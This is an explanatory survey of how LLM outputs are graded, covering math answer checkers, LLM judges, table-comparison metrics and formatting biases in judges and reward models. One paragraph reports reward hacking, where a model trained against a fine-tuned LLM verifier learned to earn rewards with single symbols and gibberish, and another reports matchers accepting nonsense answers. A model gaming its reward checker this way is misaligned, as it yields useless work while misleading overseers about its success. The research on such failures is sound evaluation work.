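*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the errors of three rule-based checkers. GPT-4o labelled 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets as correct or incorrect. On a sample of 1,000 responses, which also covered a fifth, general-science dataset, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study then tested the checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.98 throughout. Recall, the share of correct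 answers that the checker accepts, was lower and varied by dataset.

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

VERL's checker mainly compares strings and does not interpret LaTeX, which probably explains why it trails on every dataset. But the other two also reject about one correct answer in eight on Skywork-OR1 and about half on the science questions. In one rejected case, the reference gave the number of intersections of a polygon's diagonals as C(n, 4), "n choose 4", and the model wrote the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference angle was π/4 and the model answered 45°. Nothing marks π/4 as an angle, so a checker without access to the question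 cannot determine whether the two match.

Recall also fell as the models that produced the answers got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving hard problems that weaker models can't, since those problems tend to have more complicated answers. Such a checker understates strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

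In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of the roughly 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. They kept only the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected, and had two language models re-judge each one. Both models judged about 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

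Although 38.5% of the answers Prime Verifier rejected were correct, the share of correct answers it rejected could be as low as about 10%. It accepted at most about 774,000 of the million responses, so it rejected at least 87,000 of 861,000 correct ones. The true share is above 10% if many responses were wrong or had no box. Gupta and Joshi cite a figure lower than 38.5% from another study, in which 16.4% of the answers marked wrong for one model were correct.

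Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven types. Differences of language were the most common, followed by formatting and then notation.

| Type | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | `N=n` | `n` |
| Notation | `(-\infty, -5)` | `k < -5` |
| Equivalent expression | `2^{-2/3}` | `\frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{4}}` |
| Number | `\frac{600}{7}` | `85.71` |
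| Set or list | `(1,2), (3,4)` | `{(1,2), (3,4)}` |
| Symbol | `P(x)` | `p(x)` |

Some pairs differ in content. For example, 85.71 only approximates 600/7, and another pair matches 1.27% with 1.3%. Neither approximation would be correct if the question required an exact value. Part of the 38.5% therefore reflects a lenient view of what counts as the same answer, and only the rest comes from how the checker handles encodings.

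### Using a language model to match answers

A human reader would accept many of the rejected answers, which suggests that an LLM should do the matching. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the reference is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), for example, a grader should accept "all real numbers except −4". Other benchmarks avoid this problem by including only questions whose answers SymPy can represent, but that excludes many good ones. Luong and colleagues instead prompt Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each final answer and compare it with the reference. They checked its grades on 800 answers against human grades. The table shows its error rates alongside the MATH-500 rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

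| Answers | Matcher | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% |
| MATH-500 | LLM | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% (1 of 275) | 1.5% (8 of 525) |

The two LLM results differ too much to support a general claim that LLMs match answers better or worse than rules. A strong model with a careful prompt made few errors in either direction, but the sample is small, and one error in 275 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded some of its own solutions, and the study did not run a rule-based checker on the same answers.

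Benchmark scores can make the weaker LLM checker look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 60% of the problems correctly. With the MATH-500 error rates, the rule-based checker would give a score of 53.8%, since it rejects 10.4% of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The LLM checker would give 63.7%, which is closer to the true score because many of its errors cancel out. Yet it would misjudge 23% of the answers, against 6% for the rule-based checker.

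A hybrid checker applies the rules first and asks an LLM only about the answers they reject. If the rules have recall R and the LLM accepts a share s of the correct answers that the rules rejected, the combined recall is R + (1 − R)s. On Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify had a recall of 0.877, and an LLM fine-tuned for verification accepted 84% of the correct answers that it missed. The formula gives a combined recall of 0.980, and the measured recall was 0.976. Precision fell only from 0.988 to 0.980, because the LLM does not recheck answers that the rules accepted. Among small LLMs used alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted about as many correct answers as Math-Verify (88% to 96%, depending on the dataset), with somewhat lower precision. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted only 72% to 78%, and the researchers note that smaller models can overthink simple cases.

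LLM matchers also accept some strings that no rule-based checker would. Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 problems with nonsense, such as a single `{`, or with wrong answers accompanied by an explanation or by HTML or Markdown markup. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers with an explanation. Qwen2.5-14B accepted none of those but 16.4% of the ones with markup, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% in each of the main categories. xVerify, a small model that gives a verdict without writing out reasoning first, accepted at most 1.1%.

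If the same checker supplies the rewards in RLVR, rejecting correct answers slows learning, and the model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues raised a model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points by adding an LLM to Math-Verify during training. But when they used an LLM they had fine-tuned as a verifier, the model learned to earn rewards with single symbols and gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed.

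## Tables in HTML, Markdown, LaTeX and JSON

A table's content includes the text in its cells and the arrangement that connects each value to its row and column headings. Formats express this arrangement differently, and some can't express all of it. Researchers mostly use table metrics to compare parsers (programs or models that extract tables from PDFs and images), but the metrics work for any model that outputs a table.

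### Comparing tables as HTML trees

The most common metric is TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity), which researchers introduced along with PubTabNet, a large collection of table images. Newer benchmarks still use it, including *MORE* (2026), which covers documents in 149 languages.

TEDS treats an HTML table as a tree. The root is the table, its branches are the rows, and the leaves are the cells. Each cell node holds its text and the number of rows and columns it covers. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to turn the output's tree P into the reference tree R. Adding, deleting or relabelling a node costs 1. Changing the text of a cell costs between 0 and 1, namely the edit distance between the two texts divided by the length of the longer one. If d is the total cost and |P| and |R| are the numbers of nodes, then

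TEDS = 1 − d / max(|P|, |R|)

Suppose the reference is a 2×2 table written as bare rows:

`<table><tr><td>Method</td><td>Score</td></tr><tr><td>A</td><td>1.12</td></tr></table>`

An HTML table with two rows of two cells is a tree of seven nodes, counting the table, the rows and the cells. An author can also wrap the heading row in a `thead` tag and the other rows in `tbody`, and write heading cells as `th` instead of `td`. These choices change the tree but not the text of any cell.

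| Output | Nodes | d | TEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rows, all cells correct | 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| With `thead` and `tbody`, all cells correct | 9 | 2 | 0.78 |
| With `thead`, `tbody` and `th`, all cells correct | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Bare rows, 1.12 written as 112 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The output with a wrong value scores higher than two outputs with no errors. The penalty for the `thead` and `tbody` wrappers shrinks as tables grow. A bare table with m rows and n columns has 1 + m + mn nodes, so adding both wrappers lowers the score by 2 / (3 + m + mn). The drop is 0.22 for the 2×2 table and 0.016 for a table with 20 rows and five columns.

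The pipeline can avoid the penalty by normalizing the markup before it builds the trees. If it removes the wrapper tags, keeps their contents and renames `th` to `td`, the top three outputs become the same seven-node tree and all score 1.00. The output with the lost decimal point still scores 0.96, because normalization doesn't make TEDS more sensitive to wrong values.

*Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (Soric, Manolescu and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 extraction methods on about 86,000 pages. It reduces the markup in every output and reference to three HTML tags before scoring, so that no method loses credit for its choice of tags. The paper doesn't report scores without this step, so its effect on the results is unknown.

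Normalization also removes information about which rows are headings, so it is unsuitable for testing whether a model recognizes them. In some tasks, styling matters too. In *CSPO*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2026) train models to turn images of tables into LaTeX code that reproduces the lines, alignment and bold type. They argue that a single score such as TEDS is an ambiguous training reward because it can reward a table with the wrong structure or penalize correct content. They therefore add separate rewards for components such as structure, cell appearance and column alignment, and an LLM marks each one right or wrong.

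### Comparing tables as grids

GriTS (grid table similarity) compares two grids of cells instead of two trees. It finds the rows and columns that line up best and compares the cells in matching positions. If f is the similarity of two matched cells, from 0 to 1, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of positions in the two grids, then

GriTS = 2 × (sum of f over matched positions) / (|P| + |R|)

This is set-F1 with partial credit. In the content version, f depends on the longest sequence of characters the two texts share in the same order. In the topology version, f is the area two cells share divided by the total area they cover. Wrapper tags don't appear in the grid, so the three correct outputs above all score 1. An output missing the bottom row would score 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67.

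GriTS can still penalize a harmless change of format. Suppose an HTML reference has the heading "Score" spanning two columns, with one value under each. A model writing Markdown has to repeat "Score" in both columns. The content version of GriTS gives this table 1.0, because it copies a merged cell's text into every position the cell covers. The topology version gives 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, because each "Score" cell covers only half the area of the merged one. TEDS gives 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, because one cell has the wrong width and another is extra.

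A third metric, SCORE, converts tables from any format into a list of cells with their positions. It scores the position and the text of cells separately, and it tolerates small shifts of rows or columns. Horn and Keuper point out that this tolerance may hide real errors. All three metrics compare cell text as strings, so a dash and "N/A" count as different even if both mean a missing value.

### Agreement with human ratings

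Horn and Keuper tested how well these metrics match human judgment. They took 451 LaTeX tables from papers posted on arXiv in December 2025, placed them on 100 synthetic PDF pages, and ran 21 parsers on the pages. They knew exactly what each table contained because they had its LaTeX source. Three people each rated the same 518 pairs of original and extracted tables from 0 to 10 for how well the extracted table preserved the values, the headings and the links between them. On average, two raters' scores for the same pair differed by 1.2 points.

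The table shows how closely each grader's scores followed the average human rating. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the rankings agree.

| Grader | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| TEDS | 0.684 | 0.717 |
| GriTS (average of topology and content) | 0.698 | 0.765 |
| SCORE (average of position and text) | 0.637 | 0.687 |
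| Mistral-Small-2603, the weakest of eight LLM judges | 0.756 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 0.929 | 0.884 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.939 | 0.891 |

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 may be too high because the raters saw a list of possible differences that the same model had produced. Gemma, which did not help make the list, did almost as well, but the list may still have steered the raters toward the kinds of errors that language models in general notice. The best judges also agreed with one another more (0.93 to 0.95) than the human raters did (0.81 to 0.91), so they may share some biases.

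GriTS ignores wrapper tags, yet its scores agreed with human ratings only slightly better than TEDS scores did. The choice of tags therefore probably explains little of the gap between the metrics and the raters. The gap more likely arises because the metrics compare cell text as strings and penalize flattened headings.

The choice of grader also affected which parser scored higher. TEDS ranked MinerU2.5 above Mathpix (0.78 against 0.74), but Gemma, as the judge, scored Mathpix higher (8.53 against 6.49 out of 10). TEDS could not score the parser PyMuPDF4LLM because its output had no table structure, but Gemma gave it 5.25.

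The judges compared a LaTeX reference with tables in HTML, Markdown, LaTeX or plain text, so they evidently handled mixed encodings on the whole. But Horn and Keuper don't report agreement by format, and each parser has a preferred output format, so the data can't separate the effect of format from extraction quality. A high correlation could also hide a small bias. If a judge took half a point off every Markdown table, its correlation with the raters would hardly change.

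They also replaced their main prompt, which tells the judge to accept different formats, with a one-line prompt that asks only how well the tables match. This lowered the Pearson correlation for seven of the eight judges, typically by about 0.05. The short prompt also left out the other grading criteria, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing format instruction alone.

### Scoring JSON

Sorting the keys, which was enough for the football fixture, doesn't help when models choose different structures for the same table:

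- `[{"Method": "A", "Score": 1.12}]` has one object per row.
- `[["Method", "Score"], ["A", 1.12]]` has one list per row, starting with the headings.
- `{"Method": ["A"], "Score": [1.12]}` has one list per column.

Comparing the parsed data would accept only the structure that the reference uses. A more tolerant scorer can convert each version into facts, each with a row label, a column heading and a value, such as (A, Score, 1.12), and compute set-F1 over them. This ignores the order of rows and columns, but the scorer has to know which column contains the row labels.

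Converting a table to JSON can also lose content. A parser that reads 0.50 as a number normally returns 0.5, which drops a digit that may show the precision of a measurement. Repeated headings can erase whole columns. Suppose a table has a "Score" column under both Task 1 and Task 2, and a model writes each row as an object with two "Score" keys. Many parsers, including Python's standard one, keep only the last value for a repeated key, so the Task 1 results never reach the scorer. Benchmark designers can avoid these problems by specifying the structure, the key names and whether numbers should be strings.

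JSON can also serve as an intermediate form for grading answers written in ordinary prose. *TableEval* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 2,325 questions about 617 tables and a grading method called SEAT. An LLM extracts the response's answer to each part of the question, writes these answers as JSON and marks each one true or false against the reference. The pipeline then computes F1 from the marks. On a random 5% sample, SEAT's scores with GPT-4o as the grader had a Pearson correlation of 0.937 with human ratings, compared with 0.867 when GPT-4o rated the whole response from 1 to 10 and 0.178 for a conventional F1 score. SEAT also did better with two other grading models. But it splits the question into parts as well as changing the format, so the gain may have little to do with JSON.

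### How well models read tables in each format

An LLM judge has to read a table before grading it. Several studies have tested whether the format affects how well models read tables. They gave models the same table in different encodings and asked questions about it.

Zhu and colleagues converted the TableEval tables to three formats and tested three models. The scores are SEAT's F1, in percent. The structure questions are about how many rows and columns a table has or which cells are merged.

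| Model | Questions | HTML | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | Structure | 73.0 | 65.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | All | 72.5 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Structure | 52.6 | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 53.2 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Structure | 31.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |

Markdown scores lower overall mainly because of the structure questions. For GPT-4o, the three formats were within about two points of each other on looking up information and on numerical analysis. The biggest gap was in detecting merged cells, where GPT-4o scored 74.8 with HTML and 34.1 with Markdown. Zhu and colleagues conclude that HTML and LaTeX help models understand structure. But Markdown can't mark merged cells, so the low score may reflect missing information rather than difficulty reading the format. The gap was much smaller for counting rows and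 columns, which a model can do from Markdown (71.4 with HTML and 65.3 with Markdown).

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, support this reading. They compared six formats, including their own extension of Markdown, which is called LTEM and can mark merged cells. Five models answered 4,356 questions about 1,089 synthetic tables. The prompt that generated the questions ruled out any mention of merging, headers or layout, so the questions were about values. Average accuracy was nearly the same in five of the six formats:

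| Format | Accuracy, synthetic tables | Invalid responses | Accuracy, HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3% | 0.14% | 28.9% |
| HTML | 81.2% | 0.11% | 29.5% |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0% | 0.15% | 28.1% |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 0.15% | 28.5% |
| CSV | 80.8% | 0.09% | 26.6% |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 2.67% | 29.2% |

LaTeX's low score on the synthetic tables is mostly due to Qwen3-235B, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the average gap between LTEM and LaTeX. Kim and colleagues count the questions that each model got right with only one of the two formats. These counts imply that accuracy was lower with LaTeX than with LTEM by about 15 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and by 0.2 to 1.1 points for each of the other four models. On HiTab, a set of real tables with nested headings, LaTeX came second.

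The ranking of formats on HiTab also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. The table above uses exact match after normalization. When the researchers instead extracted the numbers and compared them with a tolerance, LaTeX came first and LTEM last. The measured rate for HTML rose from 29.5% to 51.9%, a much larger change than any caused by the table format. However, the two rates are comparable only if the numeric scoring covers the same questions as exact match.

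Kim and colleagues also had models write tables in each format from a verbal description and scored them by string similarity to a reference. HTML scored 0.913, CSV 0.618 and Markdown 0.549. They attribute the low CSV and Markdown scores to those formats' lack of support for complex structures. String similarity can also favor wordy formats, because correct tags count toward the score. If a row should contain A and 9 but the model writes A and 4, the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 in CSV (`A,4`) but 1 − 1/29 = 0.97 in HTML, where the row `<tr><td>A</td><td>4</td></tr>` has 29 characters. So the scores are not a fair comparison of how well models write each format unless the scorer removes the markup first.

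*TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) includes JSON among its input formats. It has 500 multiple-choice questions about tables from mobile-network standards, and a model gets a question right if the most common of its 16 answers is correct.

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
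| Gemma-27B | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

HTML gave the best result for five of the seven models, but the largest gap between any two text formats was 3.4 points. One point is five questions, so many of these differences could be chance. The selection of questions may also have helped HTML and JSON slightly, because the models that filtered the harder questions read the tables in those two formats. Markdown used the fewest tokens, averaging 707 per table against 893 for JSON and 1,224 for HTML. Models did much worse with images of the tables than with text. Given images, Gemma-27B scored 53.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2%.

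### What this means for an LLM judge

These reading results can help evaluators choose a judge's input format. Markdown doesn't preserve merged cells, so a Markdown reference is unsuitable for grading them. Some models have trouble with a particular format, as Qwen3-235B did with LaTeX, and evaluators should be wary of using them to grade tables in that format. For questions about values, most capable models read HTML, Markdown and JSON about equally well.

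The question-answering results don't show how often a judge's verdict would change if the table were re-encoded. Answering a question usually means finding or combining a few values, while a judge may have to compare every cell of two tables in different formats, which could make the format matter more. But the judge also has a reference, which could make the task easier. A judge may also prefer the look of one format even when it reads both perfectly, and question answering can't detect that.

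To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to give a judge the same extracted table in two formats that both preserve its content, keep the reference and prompt the same, and compute the excess flip rate. Neither Horn and Keuper's comparison with human ratings nor the three question-answering studies did this. Horn and Keuper's 518 rated pairs would be a good starting point, because the human ratings could also show which of two conflicting verdicts was closer to the truth.

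## Changing only the formatting of an answer an LLM judge reads

For prose answers, researchers have come closer to the experiment missing for tables. They change the spacing or Markdown of one answer and compare how LLM judges grade the versions. The measured effects range from almost nothing to a near-unanimous preference for one format.

### Blank lines, extra spaces and indentation

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library from RAND, a US research organization, that generates test answers for any LLM judge. Three of its tests change only the layout, by adding or removing blank lines between paragraphs, inserting clusters of spaces within lines, or indenting lines. Other tests paraphrase the answer, change its length or send it again unchanged.

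The researchers ran the tests on four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) and three benchmarks of free-form text. On PERSUADE, the judges grade school students' essays from 1 to 6. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, which concern harmful content and misuse, they mostly give yes-or-no verdicts. To limit the cost, the researchers picked ten items from each benchmark. A judge's score on a test is the percentage of its grades that match the expected grade, and the table shows the average over the four judges. The results list the layout tests only by number, so the labels here assume that the numbers follow the order in which the paper describes the tests.

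| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Extra spaces | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indentation | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Same text repeated | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. The layout tests score below the paraphrase test on PERSUADE and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS the paraphrase test scores 15 to 25 points below each layout test. The researchers acknowledge that FORTRESS is an exception to the low layout scores, but they still state their conclusion in general terms.

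Showing that layout changes reduce reliability also requires a baseline, and the closest one here is the repetition test. On PERSUADE, the judges scored 37.5% on unaltered essays, which is lower than their score on two of the three layout tests. The 35% for blank lines is therefore weak evidence of any effect from blank lines. Dev and colleagues describe the repetition test as a check of whether a judge agrees with itself, but they define all their scores as agreement with an expected grade. If the 37.5% is agreement with the expected grade, the judges usually missed that grade even when the layout was unchanged. If it is self-agreement, the judges' grades vary so much between runs that this variation could account for all of the layout results.

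Counting matches with an expected grade can also hide a real effect of layout. Suppose the expected grade for an essay is 4, and a judge gives the original a 3 and the indented version a 5. Both grades are wrong, so the number of matches stays the same, although indentation raised the grade by two points. If the judge instead gives the indented version a 4, indentation appears to make the judge more accurate. Comparing the judge's two grades directly, and subtracting rerun noise as Weng and colleagues did for safety judges, would avoid both problems.

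The error sizes on PERSUADE give a somewhat different picture from the match rates. The paper lists each judge's average distance from the expected mark. Averaged over the four judges, this is 1.30 marks for blank lines, 0.50 for extra spaces, 0.68 for indentation, 0.95 for paraphrase and 0.83 for repetition. Of the formatting tests, only blank lines produced larger errors than paraphrasing. Three of the four judges had larger errors with blank lines than with repetition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rose from 0.4 to 1.3 marks. This may be a real effect, but it isn't clearly an error, because paragraphing is part of good writing and a judge may be right to give a different mark to an essay without visible paragraph breaks.

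HarmBench provides the best support for the claim about formatting, as all three layout tests there scored 6 to 22 points below both the paraphrase and the repetition tests. But the samples are so small that a single verdict moves one judge's score on a test by 7 to 10 points. The judges also differed widely, with scores from 40% to 93% on the test with extra spaces. The researchers had GPT-4o mini make the layout changes and Gemini 3 Pro check them, although a short program could have inserted the spaces and guaranteed that every word stayed the same. A human reviewer accepted the altered texts without edits.

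So the experiment suggests that layout affects some judges on some tasks, but it doesn't show that layout matters more than wording. Dev and colleagues also suggest that typos are more likely to disrupt judges than changes of meaning, but none of the tests altered spelling. (They also tested judges on edited agent transcripts, which raise different problems.)

### Markdown against plain prose

Adding headings, bullet points and bold type has produced much larger effects. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and asked which was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs for 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. The judges could choose either answer or call a tie, and an unbiased judge should always call a tie. The measure of bias is

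bias = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for prose

The bias runs from −1 to +1. A bias of +0.76 could mean that Markdown won 88% of the pairs and prose 12%, or that Markdown won 76% and the rest were ties.

In the original pairs, the Markdown answer always came first, so a judge that favored the first answer would have appeared to favor Markdown. Soumik therefore also tested each pair in the opposite order and averaged the results. For comparison, Soumik measured verbosity bias, using pairs in which the longer answer added detail but no new facts, and position bias, using two identical answers.

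| Judge | Markdown bias, all questions | Mathematics | Creative writing | Verbosity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, so the order of the answers cannot explain these numbers. Markdown bias exceeded verbosity bias for every judge except Llama, whose verbosity bias was slightly larger, although Soumik reports that Markdown bias was larger for all of them. On the mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Markdown version every time, in both orders. Each topic's figure comes from only 20 comparisons, so small differences between topics mean little, but four of the five judges had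 a much larger Markdown bias on mathematics than on creative writing.

A bias this large could distort benchmarks that rank models by how often a judge prefers their answers. If two models write equally good answers, the one that uses more Markdown could win most of the comparisons. Formatting may matter less when one answer is clearly better, but Soumik's pairs can't show how much less, because the two answers in each pair are meant to be equally good. The test also assumes that Gemini kept the content the same when it changed the formatting. If it dropped a detail from some prose versions, the judge would be right to prefer Markdown in those cases.

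The judging prompt was short and did not mention formatting. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but both biases remained large. A prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric, run in both orders, raised Claude's bias slightly to 0.73. Soumik recommends that evaluators remove formatting before judging or tell the judge to ignore it, but did not test either method among the study's nine strategies.

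### Whether formatting makes an answer better

One objection to calling this a bias is that headings and lists help people read. If readers find the Markdown version more useful, a judge that prefers it is responding to a real difference in usefulness. The results by topic fit this view, since structure is more useful in a worked solution than in a story.

Soumik tested the objection on 30 of the pairs by asking two people, the author and a volunteer, which answer they would rather read and use. The table compares their choices with the judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

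| | Chose Markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

The people always picked one answer, but the judges could call a tie, and Llama did so on about a quarter of the pairs. Excluding ties, Llama chose Markdown 96% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the people. The gap between Llama and the people is therefore larger than it appears in the raw percentages.

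Two people are a small sample, and one of them designed the study. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, which suggests that their choices were often arbitrary. Soumik puts the uncertainty at about 13 points either way, so even a human rate of 70% would be well below those of Claude and both Gemini models. The 30 pairs may also not be typical of the whole set, since Llama's bias was +0.70 on them and +0.40 across all the questions.

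The two groups also received the answers in different encodings. The people saw rendered Markdown, with real headings and bold type. Soumik writes that this matched what the judges saw, but a language model receives the number signs and asterisks as tokens. The study therefore compares people's preference for formatted pages with judges' preference for strings that contain markup. That comparison is reasonable if the judge is supposed to predict what users will like on a screen, but it cannot show whether the judges value the structure for the same reasons as a reader or have learned that good answers tend to contain such characters.

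Larger data on human preferences come from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,113 votes on 116 models. They fitted a model of the form

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

where β_A and β_B are the general strengths of the two AI models, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The function σ converts any number to a probability. Because every AI model has its own strength, a feature doesn't get credit merely because popular models use it a lot. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

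| Feature | Tested alone | With the other four | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more of every measured feature, so the statistical model splits the effect among them. The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements. On those votes, the estimate for bold text is 20.4% when the model includes only formatting, so the change of sample does not explain the fall to 11.0%.

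These effects are modest. A 19% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 54.3%, and an 11% increase raises it to 52.6%. These effects aren't directly comparable with Soumik's figures, which compare full Markdown with none, but both sources suggest that people lean toward formatted answers but don't prefer them nearly every time.

Small effects on single votes can still change a ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, the ratings barely changed overall (they had a 0.985 correlation with the unadjusted ratings), but Mistral Small 2603 fell from 9th to 33rd and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The public Compar:IA leaderboard lets users switch off a similar adjustment for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st with the adjustment and 47th without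 it.

If formatting sways voters regardless of content, adjusting a ranking for it removes a bias, but if stronger models organize their answers better, the adjustment also discards part of what makes them good. To look for evidence of which is true, the researchers compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with all seven. For example, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.703, against 0.717 for the raw ranking. All these differences were small enough to be chance, so the comparison gives no reason to think that adjusting for formatting makes a ranking reflect capability better.

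Voters also seem to rely less on formatting once they have seen more of a conversation. In a statistical model that included only formatting, an extra standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when users voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when they voted after several. Users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues note that only an experiment that randomly varies how the same content is presented could separate the explanations.

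The objection is therefore partly right for judges that rate how helpful an answer is to a person, for which a small preference for Markdown would be appropriate. But four of the five judges had much stronger preferences than people did. Formatting is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct, so even GPT-4o's small preference would be an error in a judge that grades correctness.

### Format bias in reward models

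Developers often grade answers during training with a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of a written verdict. The model being trained learns to produce answers that get high numbers. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) define format bias as a reward model giving systematically different scores to answers with the same content, such as one in Markdown and one in plain text. Training with such a model encourages good presentation at the expense of correctness.

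RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, measures the effect of style using pairs of a better and a worse answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The better answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, both answers have the same style on the Normal split, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three splits.

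Sun and colleagues tested six open reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Their accuracy averages 88.1% on the Easy split, 74.2% on Normal and 46.2% on Hard, which is slightly worse than chance. Style works against the better answer in the Hard split, but the result reflects length and detail as well as Markdown. Of the split's three pairings, one differs in style only by length and detail, one only by Markdown and one by both.

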